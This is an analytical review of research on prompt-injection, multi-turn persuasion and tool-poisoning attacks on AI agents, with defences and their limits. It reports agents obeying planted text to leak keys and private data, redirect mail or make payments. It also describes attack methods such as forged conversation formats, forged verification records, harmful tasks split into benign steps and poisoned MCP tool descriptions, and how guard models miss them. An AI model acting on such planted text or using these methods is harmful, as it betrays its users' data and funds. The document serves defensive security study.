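An attacker may not know which model an agent uses, so it matters whether text that works on one model also works on others. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all 13 models and two more. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

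Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks on the most robust models exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. But Opus 4.5 failed in only 13 scenarios, and these may have been the easiest to attack. If so, the choice of scenarios would explain part of the high transfer rate.

Hofer and colleagues also found that attacks that work on a weak model seldom work on stronger models from other companies. They took token-swapped texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. The texts worked in 22% to 36% of trials on larger Qwen models, but in fewer than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The general version worked in 7.7% of trials on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

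A defender who tests a strong model only with attacks developed against weak models will therefore overestimate its safety. Attacks that beat a strong model take more work to develop, but an attacker can probably reuse them on weaker models.

### What changes with real accounts and real channels

The competition and AgentDojo both used controlled environments. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) instead set up a working agent on a rented server. They used OpenClaw, which can run commands, read mail and take part in group chats, and gave it live test accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. Their 169 test cases covered seven channels and five harmful goals: sending out wallet files, turning off the firewall, running an untrusted script, leaking a summary of private mail and transferring cryptocurrency. An attack succeeded if the planted content influenced the agent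 and the agent achieved the goal, whether or not the attack stayed hidden.

The table gives the attack success rate per case, with the three group-chat channels (WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack) combined.

| Channel | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
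| File on the agent's machine | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Link to a code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public tutorial page | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Every attack through group chats succeeded because OpenClaw marked all group members' messages as coming from the user, while it marked emails and files as tool results. The models therefore had no marker to tell a stranger's request from the owner's, and the attacker didn't need to disguise the request. The fault is in the software around the model, so a better model wouldn't fix it.

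The repository cases don't depend on persuasion either, because the harmful code ran as soon as the agent loaded the package. Without these two rows, 150 cases of planted text remain. Opus 4.6 failed in one of them (0.7%), Kimi K2.5 in 6%, and the other three models in 18% to 21%. The choice of model therefore makes more difference in these cases than in the totals, but the way the application labels its inputs can cancel the benefit of a more resistant model.

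The results for files again show how much it helps an attacker to stay close to the task. The user had asked the agent to work through a to-do list in order, and the planted text was in that list, so the user had in effect told the agent to follow the file. That can't be the whole explanation, because the user also asked the agent to follow the steps in the tutorial, and four of the five models never obeyed the text planted there. Perhaps goals such as forwarding private mail look less out of place on a to-do list than in a programming lesson.

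Zhao and colleagues ran each case once, so small differences between models mean little. They picked their ten text-based techniques from 77 after pilot runs, and they didn't adapt the texts to each model's responses the way a determined attacker would.

### What people have found on the open web

Experiments can show what planted text can do, but not how common it is or whether it has harmed anyone. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. Most of the evidence from the open web concerns the presence of injections.

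Google searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive with two to three billion pages per snapshot, for well-known injection phrases. It had Gemini judge the intent behind each match, and staff then reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, requests to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and others tried to delete files, but these looked crude and often experimental. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

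Google published no absolute number with that percentage, so the rise could mean a few dozen more pages or many thousands.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 archive and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

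Site operators had planted 78% of these, often to deal with programs that copy their content, and most were not attacks on the public. More than half were meant to disrupt the AI system, typically by making it produce nonsense. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, about 3,100 to expose bots, and about 1,500 to improve the reputation of a product, a source or a person. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets.

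Both searches started from known phrases, so they would miss text like the false bill, as well as forged data with no command in it. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions are direct attempts to override the agent's task, but that is partly because they searched for such phrases. Their counts cover the crude kind of planted text, which GPT-5 mostly ignored in Hofer and colleagues' tests.

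Khodayari and colleagues also tested the effect of these instructions by asking 13 models to summarise affected pages in 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%, probably because the structure helps a model distinguish a stray instruction from the main content.

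The clearest examples of criminal intent are two campaigns on live websites, which the security company Zscaler described in July 2026 in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One site posed as software documentation and used hidden text to tell AI agents that they had to buy a $3 licence. The other impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the official site.

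Zscaler then tried both sites on its own agent, using 26 models. Four made the payment, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Google's Gemini family. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each accepted the fake DeBank site under one set of conditions, but no model accepted it when it could also see the real one. Mascellino (2026), in a news report with the same title, notes that the tests were sandboxed. No real money was at risk, and Zscaler had not given the agent a spending limit.

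Zscaler nevertheless calls the results evidence of "measurable real-world impact". The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, goes further and states that the campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's report identifies no victim. The attacker's wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the small sum the site requested, and the site also tried to cheat human visitors.

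Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's findings with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tooling. There is strong evidence that people are planting text for agents, but very little that it has cost anyone money. Some losses may have gone unnoticed, since a user whose agent hides what it did has no reason to report one.

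## What can an attacker gain by persuading an agent over many turns?

An attacker who can keep talking to an agent can use multi-turn persuasion, leading it to a harmful step through a series of messages that may each look acceptable. Participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena could not do this. In experiments, multi-turn persuasion roughly doubled the harm that some agents did compared with a single request, but made little difference for others. Some of the increase probably comes from the extra attempts that a longer attack allows.

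### Three kinds of persuader

The attacker may be the agent's own user. If someone asks their own assistant to help with a fraud, there is no planted text and no deceived user, so the attack is closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection. But a company's agent also serves strangers, who can try to get it to do things they have no authority to request. According to *How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules*, an article from the Swiss technical university EPFL, Meta admitted in June 2026 that attackers had used simple social engineering to get its AI support assistant to give them access to Instagram accounts.

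The attacker may also be another agent. An assistant that books a holiday might negotiate with a travel company's agent, which can adapt its messages to the assistant's replies. The assistant can't ignore that agent, because the two must exchange information to make the booking.

A third party who can only plant text, such as on a web page, cannot reply to the agent. At most, this attacker can make the text look like a conversation that has already happened.

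### Why might several turns work when one request fails?

Researchers first studied this kind of attack on chat models, which produce text but can't act. In 2024 Russinovich, Salem and Eldan published Crescendo, an attack that gradually moves a conversation from harmless questions to a harmful one. The same year, Zeng and colleagues tried persuasion techniques that people use on each other. Later work offers three explanations, with varying amounts of evidence, for why gradual attacks succeed.

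One thing an attacker can gain is a record of cooperation. A model reads its own previous replies before it writes the next one, so earlier agreement may make later agreement more likely. According to *D-Judge* (2026), the Crescendo paper showed that a harmless start raises the probability of harmful text later on. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) looked for the cause inside the model by training probes that could classify single-turn examples as harmful or harmless with over 99% accuracy. By this kind of measure, models represented their replies in Crescendo conversations as less harmful than replies to the same request made all at once. The paper rightly calls this only "a possible explanation", since the experiment shows that the model's internal activity differs, but not that the difference causes the model to comply.

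Another explanation is that the attacker spreads the aim across several messages, so that no single message reveals all of it. In *SoK*, a review of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters or whether attackers just benefit from asking more often. They tried three approaches on four older chat models. GPT-4o complied with 12% of harmful requests when the attacker asked directly, 18% when the attacker repeated the request with small changes, and 71% when the attacker built up to it. On the other three models, repetition added 2 to 4 percentage points, while building up to the request added at least 39.

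That is good evidence that persistence alone doesn't explain the effect. However, a second experiment in the same review, on seven older models, had less clear results. On three of them, an attack whose messages never escalated, or escalated in random order, did just as well as one that escalated steadily. *M2S* (2025) found that putting the content of a multi-turn attack into one message often worked as well or better. What the attacker says may therefore matter more than spreading it over several turns.

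The last explanation is that safety checks look at one message at a time and miss harm that is spread across several. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,653 tasks for agents that operate a computer. Each task splits a harmful goal into steps that look legitimate separately. Agents carried out the harmful goal in 20% to 83% of tasks, depending on the model and the software around it. The study also tested four guard models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe text. They flagged fewer than 5% of tasks when they saw only the first step, and at most 27% when they saw every step. Looking at one message does hide some of the harm, but the guards missed most of the tasks even when they saw every step.

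### When a user divides up a harmful task

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) extends this question to agents with tools. It introduces STING, an automated test in which one language model plans a harmful task in stages and invents an innocent-seeming persona. A second model plays that persona and talks to the target agent. Two judges then read each reply, one to detect refusals and the other to decide whether the agent has completed the current stage. Gemini 3 Pro did the planning, and Qwen3-Next filled the other roles.

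The tasks come from AgentHarm, a collection of harmful requests for agents. The 176 harmful tasks counted in EPFL's article are 44 different tasks, each worded four ways. For the baseline, Talokar and colleagues sent each original request once. They measured the outcome with the AgentHarm score, which reflects how many hand-written checks the agent's work passes, such as calling the right tools in the right order. The score therefore measures how much of a harmful task the agent completed, rather than the attack success rate.

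| Target model | Single request | Multi-turn, best of up to 5 plans | Multi-turn, best of up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

With up to ten plans, the score roughly doubled for Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It rose by 40% for GPT-5.1, and the rise for Gemini 3 Flash was within the margin of error.

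The comparison favours the multi-turn attack, which is scored on the best result from up to ten plans of up to ten turns each, while the single request is tried once. The table therefore doesn't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of repeated attempts. A fairer baseline would send ten differently worded single requests and keep the best result.

Extra tries don't always help, though. X-Teaming, an earlier multi-turn attack designed for chat models, could use up to five plans but still scored below the single request on all five models.

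*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in research on chat models. It compared five multi-turn attacks under the same conditions, and which attack did best depended substantially on the limits on turns and retries and on the choice of judge. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

The judges in STING seem reliable. Human annotators checked 570 verdicts on refusals and 260 on whether the agent had completed a stage. The judges had 98% precision and 93% recall on refusals, and 99% precision and 94% recall on stage completion.

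Talokar and colleagues also ran the test in seven languages. Earlier studies had found chat models easier to jailbreak in languages with less training data, but the agents were not consistently more vulnerable in Urdu or Telugu than in English. According to EPFL, attackers who switched languages partway through could do much better, so testing one language at a time may miss a weakness.

### Harmless tool calls that add up to harm

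An agent can also do damage through tool calls that are each reasonable on their own, because whether the last call is harmful can depend on what the agent has already done. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) built 483 such cases, each with two to six tool calls, in simulated settings such as banking and office work. Their software first ran the calls to confirm they worked, then wrote user messages that would plausibly lead to them. GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged the results.

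Li, He and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, Qwen3-32B, two Llama models and three from Mistral. Within three live turns, the attack succeeded in more than 90% of cases against seven of them. The rate for Magistral-Small was 77.8%, which they attribute to the model's limited ability, since it rarely refused.

Li, He and colleagues tested only the final step live. They gave each agent a ready-made history in which the earlier calls had already happened, so these figures don't show that an attacker could lead an agent through the whole series. An agent that had to make those calls itself might have objected earlier or done something else that spoiled the plan.

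Most of these attacks also didn't need a history. On 390 of the cases, a single message asking for the same final action succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack. Agents recognised the malicious intent and refused in only 0.5% of cases with either method, so overcoming refusals can explain very little of the 22-point gain. The history may instead have supplied details that the last call needed. The full attack also had more live turns, and on all 483 cases, GPT-4.1's rate was 87.4% after one live turn and 93.4% after three.

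STAC is still worrying, but mainly because the agents so rarely noticed that a routine request would do harm in the circumstances.

### Do newer models resist?

The models in STING and STAC were all about a year old or older by the end of 2026. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested 14 more recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The attacks came from a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people tried to get a payment agent at a simulated bank to break its rules. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attempts in two forms, one with only the attacker's final message and one with all the attacker's messages in order. Comparing the two forms isolates the effect of the earlier messages better than STING or STAC does.

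Three of the contest's five levels allowed payments to some recipients and not others. On these levels, sending only the final message led to a forbidden payment in 10 of 39,324 trials, while sending the full series of messages did so in 130 of 37,518, a rate about 14 times as high.

However, 112 of the 130 payments came from one category of attack. Nearly all of these relied on a forged record stating that the recipient had already passed a check. Without that category, the counts are 9 and 18, too small to show much.

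The forged record worked on seven of the 14 models, though not on Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. It is more like the false data that Choi and colleagues studied than like gradual persuasion, because it gives the model a false account of what has happened and doesn't need to lower the model's resistance to breaking a rule.

A determined attacker might still succeed despite the low overall rates. Many contest entries were weak, and one participant's session accounted for 67 of the 140 forbidden payments. The replay also used fixed messages, so the later ones in each series were responding to what a different model had said. STING's attacker, by contrast, adjusted each message to the target's last reply. None of the work described here includes a comparable adaptive test on these newer models, so it is unclear how much of STING's doubling would remain.

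### When the other agent is hostile

ConVerse (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) tests an assistant that negotiates with another agent. The assistant plans a trip, a home purchase or insurance for one of 12 invented users and can read that user's emails, medical history and financial records. The other agent offers real options for the task while pursuing an attack.

Of the 864 attacks, 611 are aimed at getting private information and 253 at making the assistant act against the user's wishes. About 61% of those 253 are attempts to sell the user something unnecessary or unsuitable, and the rest involve cancelling existing plans or sending harmful emails.

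GPT-5 judged the results by comparing each conversation with a prepared list of private details and harmful actions. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in the travel tasks.

| Model | Privacy attacks | Security attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% |
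| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% |

The headline figures of up to 88% for privacy and 60% for security are both for GPT-5, but the 88% covers only travel, while the 60% covers all three areas. GPT-5's privacy figure across all three areas was 84.7%.

Results from a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly matched these, although its privacy figure for GPT-5 in travel was 81.6%. One researcher checked 120 verdicts by hand and found two errors.

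Claude Sonnet 4 gave away private details in more than half of the privacy attacks but seldom took a harmful action, so a model can resist one kind of attack but not the other. Gomaa and colleagues suggest that more capable models leak more because they are better at tailoring a plan to the user. The two models that best resisted the privacy attacks did complete less of the task, but the pattern is inconsistent, since Grok 3 covered more of the required plan than GPT-5 and leaked much less.

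In many of the leaks, the agent gave too much detail about something the other agent had a reason to ask about. An insurer may need a rough idea of what someone owns, for example, but not an itemised list. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked such details in 91% to 94% of attacks in the insurance and real estate tasks. It also leaked information unrelated to the task in 58% to 72% of attacks.

The main results include no single-message baseline, so we can't tell from them whether the length of the conversation caused the breaches. Attacks typically appeared in the second or third turn, once the agents had made some progress together. That timing is consistent with the idea that earlier cooperation lowers resistance, but it isn't a test of that idea. The results may also understate the risk from a persistent attacker, because Gomaa and colleagues told the external agent to give up after a few turns if the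 assistant resisted.

### Planting a conversation that never happened

An attacker who can only plant text can't adapt to the agent's replies, but Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) found in *ChatInject* that planted text can imitate an earlier conversation. The model may mistake this fake conversation for part of the real one. If it shows the user approving an action, the agent may carry out that action.

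Chang and colleagues used InjecAgent, a set of test cases for indirect injection, to compare several kinds of planted text on six models. Ordinary planted instructions succeeded in 15.1% of cases on average. Text that imitated the format of the model's own conversations succeeded in 45.9%, and adding a persuasive exchange raised the rate to 52.3%.

Most of the increase therefore came from the format, not the persuasion. For two of the six models, adding the exchange lowered the success rate. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge who is speaking partly by how the text looks. The result also means that an application may be exposed to the effects of a long conversation even if outsiders can't hold one with its agent.

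### Checking the whole conversation

Filters that check each message separately did little against STING. Talokar and colleagues tried three defences on Qwen3-Next, with up to five plans per task. In English, a Meta classifier that screens the user's messages reduced the AgentHarm score by 3.8%, and an OpenAI moderation service that screens both sides reduced it by 12.5%. A safety instruction in the agent's own prompt reduced it by 38.9%, but also reduced the score on harmless tasks by 5.7%. Even then, the AgentHarm score would be about 41, higher than the 35 that Qwen3-Next reached on single requests with no defence.

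Li, He and colleagues tested defences that focus the agent's attention on the whole conversation. The table shows how often STAC succeeded against GPT-4.1 by the end of each live turn, across all 483 cases.

| Defence | 1st turn | 2nd turn | 3rd turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Mark the user's text with a special character | 85.3% | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| List ten common failures to avoid | 85.1% | 91.7% | 93.2% |
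| Summarise the user's intent over the whole conversation | 79.3% | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Weigh harms and benefits over the whole conversation | 58.6% | 80.5% | 86.7% |

The two instructions to consider the whole conversation worked better than the other two. The best one cut the success rate by 28.8 percentage points on the first turn, but by only 6.7 points by the third. An agent that refuses once may still give in when the attacker adjusts the request, so defences need testing against several attempts. In ConVerse, a similar instruction telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to consider whether sharing was necessary reduced the rate of privacy breaches in travel tasks from 67.2% to 43.5%.

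A separate model could monitor the conversation instead, but Feng and colleagues found that giving guard models the full record isn't enough. One reason, according to *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), is that developers train most guard models to spot unsafe messages, whereas a harmful tool call may contain no unsafe text. The monitor has to work out whether anyone authorised the call and where the instruction behind it came from.

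*StepGuard* (2026) instructs its judge to consider what information the agent relied on, whose goal its actions served and what they caused, and then to identify the first or main unsafe step. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) notes that guards that inspect tool calls face a practical difficulty because the format of the calls varies between agent systems. It proposes letting evidence from the whole conversation influence how the agent generates its next action, so that no separate guard has to interpret the call afterwards.

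Many automated attacks use a judge model to score each of the agent's replies, then use the score to decide what to try next. *D-Judge* rewrites the replies, keeping their meaning, so that these scores no longer accurately reflect how well the attack is going. Rewriting just the first reply substantially reduced attack success. The defence should help less against a person, who can read the replies without relying on a score.

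Checking each conversation separately would miss an attack spread over several, even if every check were perfect. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues describe attackers who ask for harmless-looking parts of a harmful task in separate sessions and combine the results elsewhere. To detect such an attack, a provider would have to link the sessions, which is difficult if the attacker uses several accounts. The review analyses these attacks but does not test them, so it does not measure how often linking sessions would detect them.

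Software can check some actions without interpreting the conversation. When Uchibeke added a program that compared each payment with a list of approved recipients, there were no forbidden payments in 69,297 trials. Uchibeke's company makes the program, but the result is unsurprising, since a forged record in the conversation can't change the list. The same check wouldn't stop an unwanted payment to an approved recipient, or the harm in STAC, where the agent may have permission to make each call.

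## Where can a tool call go wrong?

An agent can have permission for every call it makes and still harm its user. Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to send their signed lease to their landlord. The model writes a tool call that names the mail-sending function and gives a recipient, a message and a file. The program around the model checks that the call is correctly formatted, that the recipient looks like an email address and that the assistant may send mail. A call that sends the lease to a stranger would pass all these checks.

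The checks test the form of the call, but the harm depends on what the user asked for and where the model got values such as the address. A valid call records neither, so to find the fault, a defender has to trace the steps around it, from the tool description the model read to the result the tool returned, and work out who could have influenced each one.

### The description

Under MCP, tools come from outside programs called servers. The client, the program around the model, connects to a server and copies each tool's name, description and parameters into the context. The model relies on this text to choose a tool and fill in the call, because it can't see the tool's code. Whoever runs the server therefore writes part of the model's context, and that text can influence the model even if the model never calls the tool.

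*MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, uses the term "tool poisoning" for hiding malicious instructions in a tool's description. The company's researchers built a tool that added two numbers, hid instructions in its description and connected it to Cursor's editor. When a user asked for an addition, the agent read the user's configuration file and private login keys and passed them to the tool in an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog left out most of the argument, so the user could not see the keys.

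In another test, the researchers connected the agent to a trusted server that sent email and a malicious one that offered the adding tool. This time the adding tool's description contained false rules for using the mail tool. The agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named someone else. This kind of attack can work without the agent calling the malicious tool, so the log may list only calls to the trusted one. The only sign of the attack would then be the address in the recipient argument.

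A server can also change a description after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull". The company recommended showing users the full descriptions, restricting the flow of data between servers, and storing a hash of each description. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and it changes if the text does. Ten days later, the company released a scanner for poisoned and altered descriptions (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025).

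MCP's written rules have changed less than the disclosure called for. The March revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025), published a few days before the disclosure, already included a rule that clients should not trust a tool's annotations (optional labels for its behaviour) unless they trust the server. The current MCP tools specification keeps that rule and also recommends that clients make clear which tools the model can see, show users the inputs to a call before sending it, and log tool use.

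According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers may no longer vary their tool lists between connections. But a list can still change over time, and the July 2026 changes include no signature or hash for tool descriptions. Servers should send change notifications to clients that have requested them, but a malicious server could withhold them.

The public registry, a directory where clients can find servers, doesn't fill this gap. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected all 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026 and found no tool definitions in any of them. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed silently, for example with a new description under the same identifiers. Much of this is probably ordinary maintenance, but 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host, and MCP doesn't notify clients that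 have already installed a server when this happens.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which tracked a registry for 89 days, recommends tying each approval to the exact text and rechecking all servers regularly. Rechecking only those with a history of changes would miss too many.

A hash can show that a description hasn't changed, but not that it is accurate. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and found a mismatch in 9.93%. They define a mismatch for a tool $T$ as

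$$\text{DCI}(T) := (\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}}) \vee (\Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}})$$

$\Phi$ stands for what the tool does and $\Psi$ for its side effects, each either as claimed in the description or as implemented in the code. A "file search" that deletes the file meets the first condition, and one that also uploads the user's query meets the second. Overclaiming, where a tool does less than described, was especially common. The 9.93% is an estimate because a language model judged the matches.

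Clients handle poisoned descriptions very differently. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested seven clients in November 2025 with tools designed to read sensitive files, record the user's activity, create deceptive links or run a remote script. Cursor was vulnerable to all four attacks. Claude Desktop blocked three and partly resisted the activity-recording one, which could still work if someone prompted the model to call the tool.

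None of the seven clients systematically scanned a tool's description when the user added it, and much of the protection came from the model refusing. Cursor ran a mix of models while most of the others ran Claude models, so the test can't show how much of the difference was due to the client. The versions tested are also a year old.

The most dependable check here is for the client to compare the tool's full description with the approved copy each time it loads the tool. The client should also log the text the model saw. Without that log, an investigator may find the wrong address but be unable to trace it to a description.

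### The choice among tools

A tool provider can attract calls without hiding instructions, because when several tools could do a job, the model chooses by reading listings that the providers wrote.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, measured how unevenly models choose between tools that do the same thing. They sorted 50 real online services into ten groups of five, with every service in a group able to do the same job, and gave seven models 100 requests per group. Each request ran five times so that every tool came first once. They then compared $P_i$, the share of choices that went to tool $i$, with an even split among the $K$ tools:

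$$\delta_{\text{API}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left| P_i - \frac{1}{K} \right|$$

With five tools, the result is 0 for an even split and 0.8 if the model always picks the same one. The models averaged between 0.25 and 0.37, so at least a quarter of their choices would have to switch to a different tool to make the split even. The best predictor of how often a tool was chosen was how closely its description matched the request, but the measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation.

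Blankenstein and colleagues also found that training a small model further on text full of one service's listing raised that service's share from 0.6% to about 13%.

Providers can also exploit these preferences. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to a tool's description led GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to use it up to ten times as often. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested praise with no checkable information by having two small OpenAI models each choose between pairs of tools. Combining four kinds of praise raised a tool's share of selections by about 43 percentage points. When the two listings were identical, appearing first rather than second raised a tool's share by about 72 points.

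In one task, the agent had to email 120 people and could choose a tool limited to 3 recipients or one that allowed 500. The smaller model never chose the 3-recipient tool when neither listing contained praise, but chose it in 20% of trials when its listing was full of praise. Putting the limits in separate fields and removing the praise raised the model's correct choices on this task from 70% to 95%. These experiments offered only two tools, so the size of the effects may differ in a real registry, which is more complex.

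A biased choice looks normal in a log because the log shows the tool the model picked but not the alternatives. The client should therefore record the whole list of tools offered to the model, in order.

Blankenstein and colleagues propose having a small model remove unsuitable tools and then picking one of the rest at random. Their filter kept 89% of the suitable tools, and 99.6% of the tools it kept were suitable. Random choice is fairer to providers, but it isn't a security measure, because if one of five suitable mail tools is malicious, it still gets a fifth of the mail.

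For sensitive functions, the developer should decide in advance which tool the assistant may use and identify it by more than its name. Under the November revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025), tool names should be unique within a server but need not be unique across servers. The current specification warns that two servers may offer tools with the same name and that server names may not be unique either. It advises clients to distinguish such tools, for example by adding a server identifier to each name. Otherwise, an allowlist entry for a mail tool could match a tool with the same name from an unknown server.

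### The arguments

The model can choose the right tool and still call it with the wrong values. In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the term "parameter poisoning" for attacks that exploit this. The attacker keeps the user's task but changes a value in it, such as a recipient or an amount. In one of their examples, an agent makes a bank transfer the user wanted but sends the money to an account number the attacker supplied, although the payee's official record is unchanged.

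Defences that look for planted commands or unexpected calls have little to detect here, as with forged sender data. A program also can't reject every value that comes from outside text, because agents often need to look things up. Wang and colleagues instead ask whether a value's source had the authority to determine it for this task. Their defence, AuthorityFlow, works in three stages.

AuthorityFlow first divides the tool results into passages that share an origin. For example, the sender's address recorded by a mail service would be one passage and the message body another. It then uses the user's request $T$ and the tool specifications to decide which passages may determine which facts. $A_T(r, f)$ is 1 if passage $r$ may determine fact $f$, and 0 if not. AuthorityFlow makes these decisions final before it examines any proposed value, so planted text can't be used to gain more authority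 later.

In the lease example, the assistant may take the landlord's address from the contact list but not from the body of a stranger's email, even if the email says the landlord has a new one. If the user had asked the assistant to send the lease to the address in that email, the body would be the correct source. Whether a passage has authority therefore depends on the task.

Next, when the agent proposes a call, AuthorityFlow traces each important argument $\theta$ back to its source:

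$$r \longrightarrow E \longrightarrow f \longrightarrow \theta$$

$E$ is the evidence in passage $r$ for a fact $f$ on which the argument depends. The recipient of the lease depends on who the landlord is and what their address is. Both facts need tracing, because an attacker could mislead the agent about which contact is the landlord without changing the contact list.

Finally, AuthorityFlow checks each fact in two ways:

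$$V(f) = S(E, f) \wedge \text{Auth}(E, f)$$

$S$ is true if the evidence supports the fact, and $\text{Auth}$ is true if its source is allowed to determine that fact. If any fact behind an important argument fails either check, the call doesn't run.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 144 user tasks based on AgentDojo, running each with and without text from an attacker. An attack succeeded if the attacker's value appeared in a call that ran. The table gives results for an agent using Qwen3.6-27B. Spotlighting is a defence that marks outside text as data, while DRIFT and CaMeL derive limits from the user's request and enforce them as the agent works.

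| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 3.5% | 93.1% |
| Spotlighting | 92.4% | 25.7% | 69.4% |
| DRIFT | 86.1% | 44.4% | 39.6% |
| CaMeL | 43.8% | 29.2% | 0.7% |
| AuthorityFlow | 82.6% | 27.1% | 9.0% |
| AuthorityFlow with repair | 84.7% | 58.3% | 9.0% |

AuthorityFlow cut the number of successful attacks from 134 to 13, but when there was no attack, the agent completed 11 fewer tasks with it than without it. With GPT-4o as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 57.6% to 5.6%, and the task completion rate without an attack fell from 81.9% to 73.6%.

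Blocking a poisoned call protects the user but leaves the task unfinished, so completion under attack was only 27.1%. An optional repair step, which proposes a new value that must pass the same checks, raised completion to 58.3%.

Wang and colleagues say AuthorityFlow offers a better balance between security and usefulness than the other defences. That is reasonable for calendar entries, but less so for large bank transfers. CaMeL let through only one attack in 144, and a bank might accept many unfinished tasks for that level of security.

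They also removed parts of AuthorityFlow one at a time. Attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time without the check on a source's authority, and 28.5% of the time without the check on evidence. Ignoring how the task affects a source's authority hardly changed the attack success rate, but task completion when there was no attack fell to 59.7%. This supports their central idea, because fixed levels of trust stopped a lot of legitimate work.

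AuthorityFlow's main weakness is that it relies on a second language model to do the checking. When Llama-3.3-70B replaced the default checker, attacks succeeded 24.3% of the time and task completion without an attack fell to 62.5%. The checker also reads text that the attacker wrote, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it needs to resist adversarial reasoning better and cost less to run. Vague requests also leave room for attacks. If the user tells the assistant to pay a bill using whatever details it contains, the bill is allowed to set the account number, so a convincing false bill could still succeed.

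An ordinary log of a poisoned tool call would show the expected tool and a plausible value. If the log also recorded the source of each important value, an investigator could see, for example, that a landlord's address came from a stranger's email.

### The permission check

Before a tool call runs, the client has to decide whether to allow it, and it may rely on information from the server it is supposed to restrain. An MCP server can label its own tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or able to reach outside systems. In March, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) pointed out that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. They say these labels can inform a decision, but any guarantee has to come from something like network controls or a sandbox.

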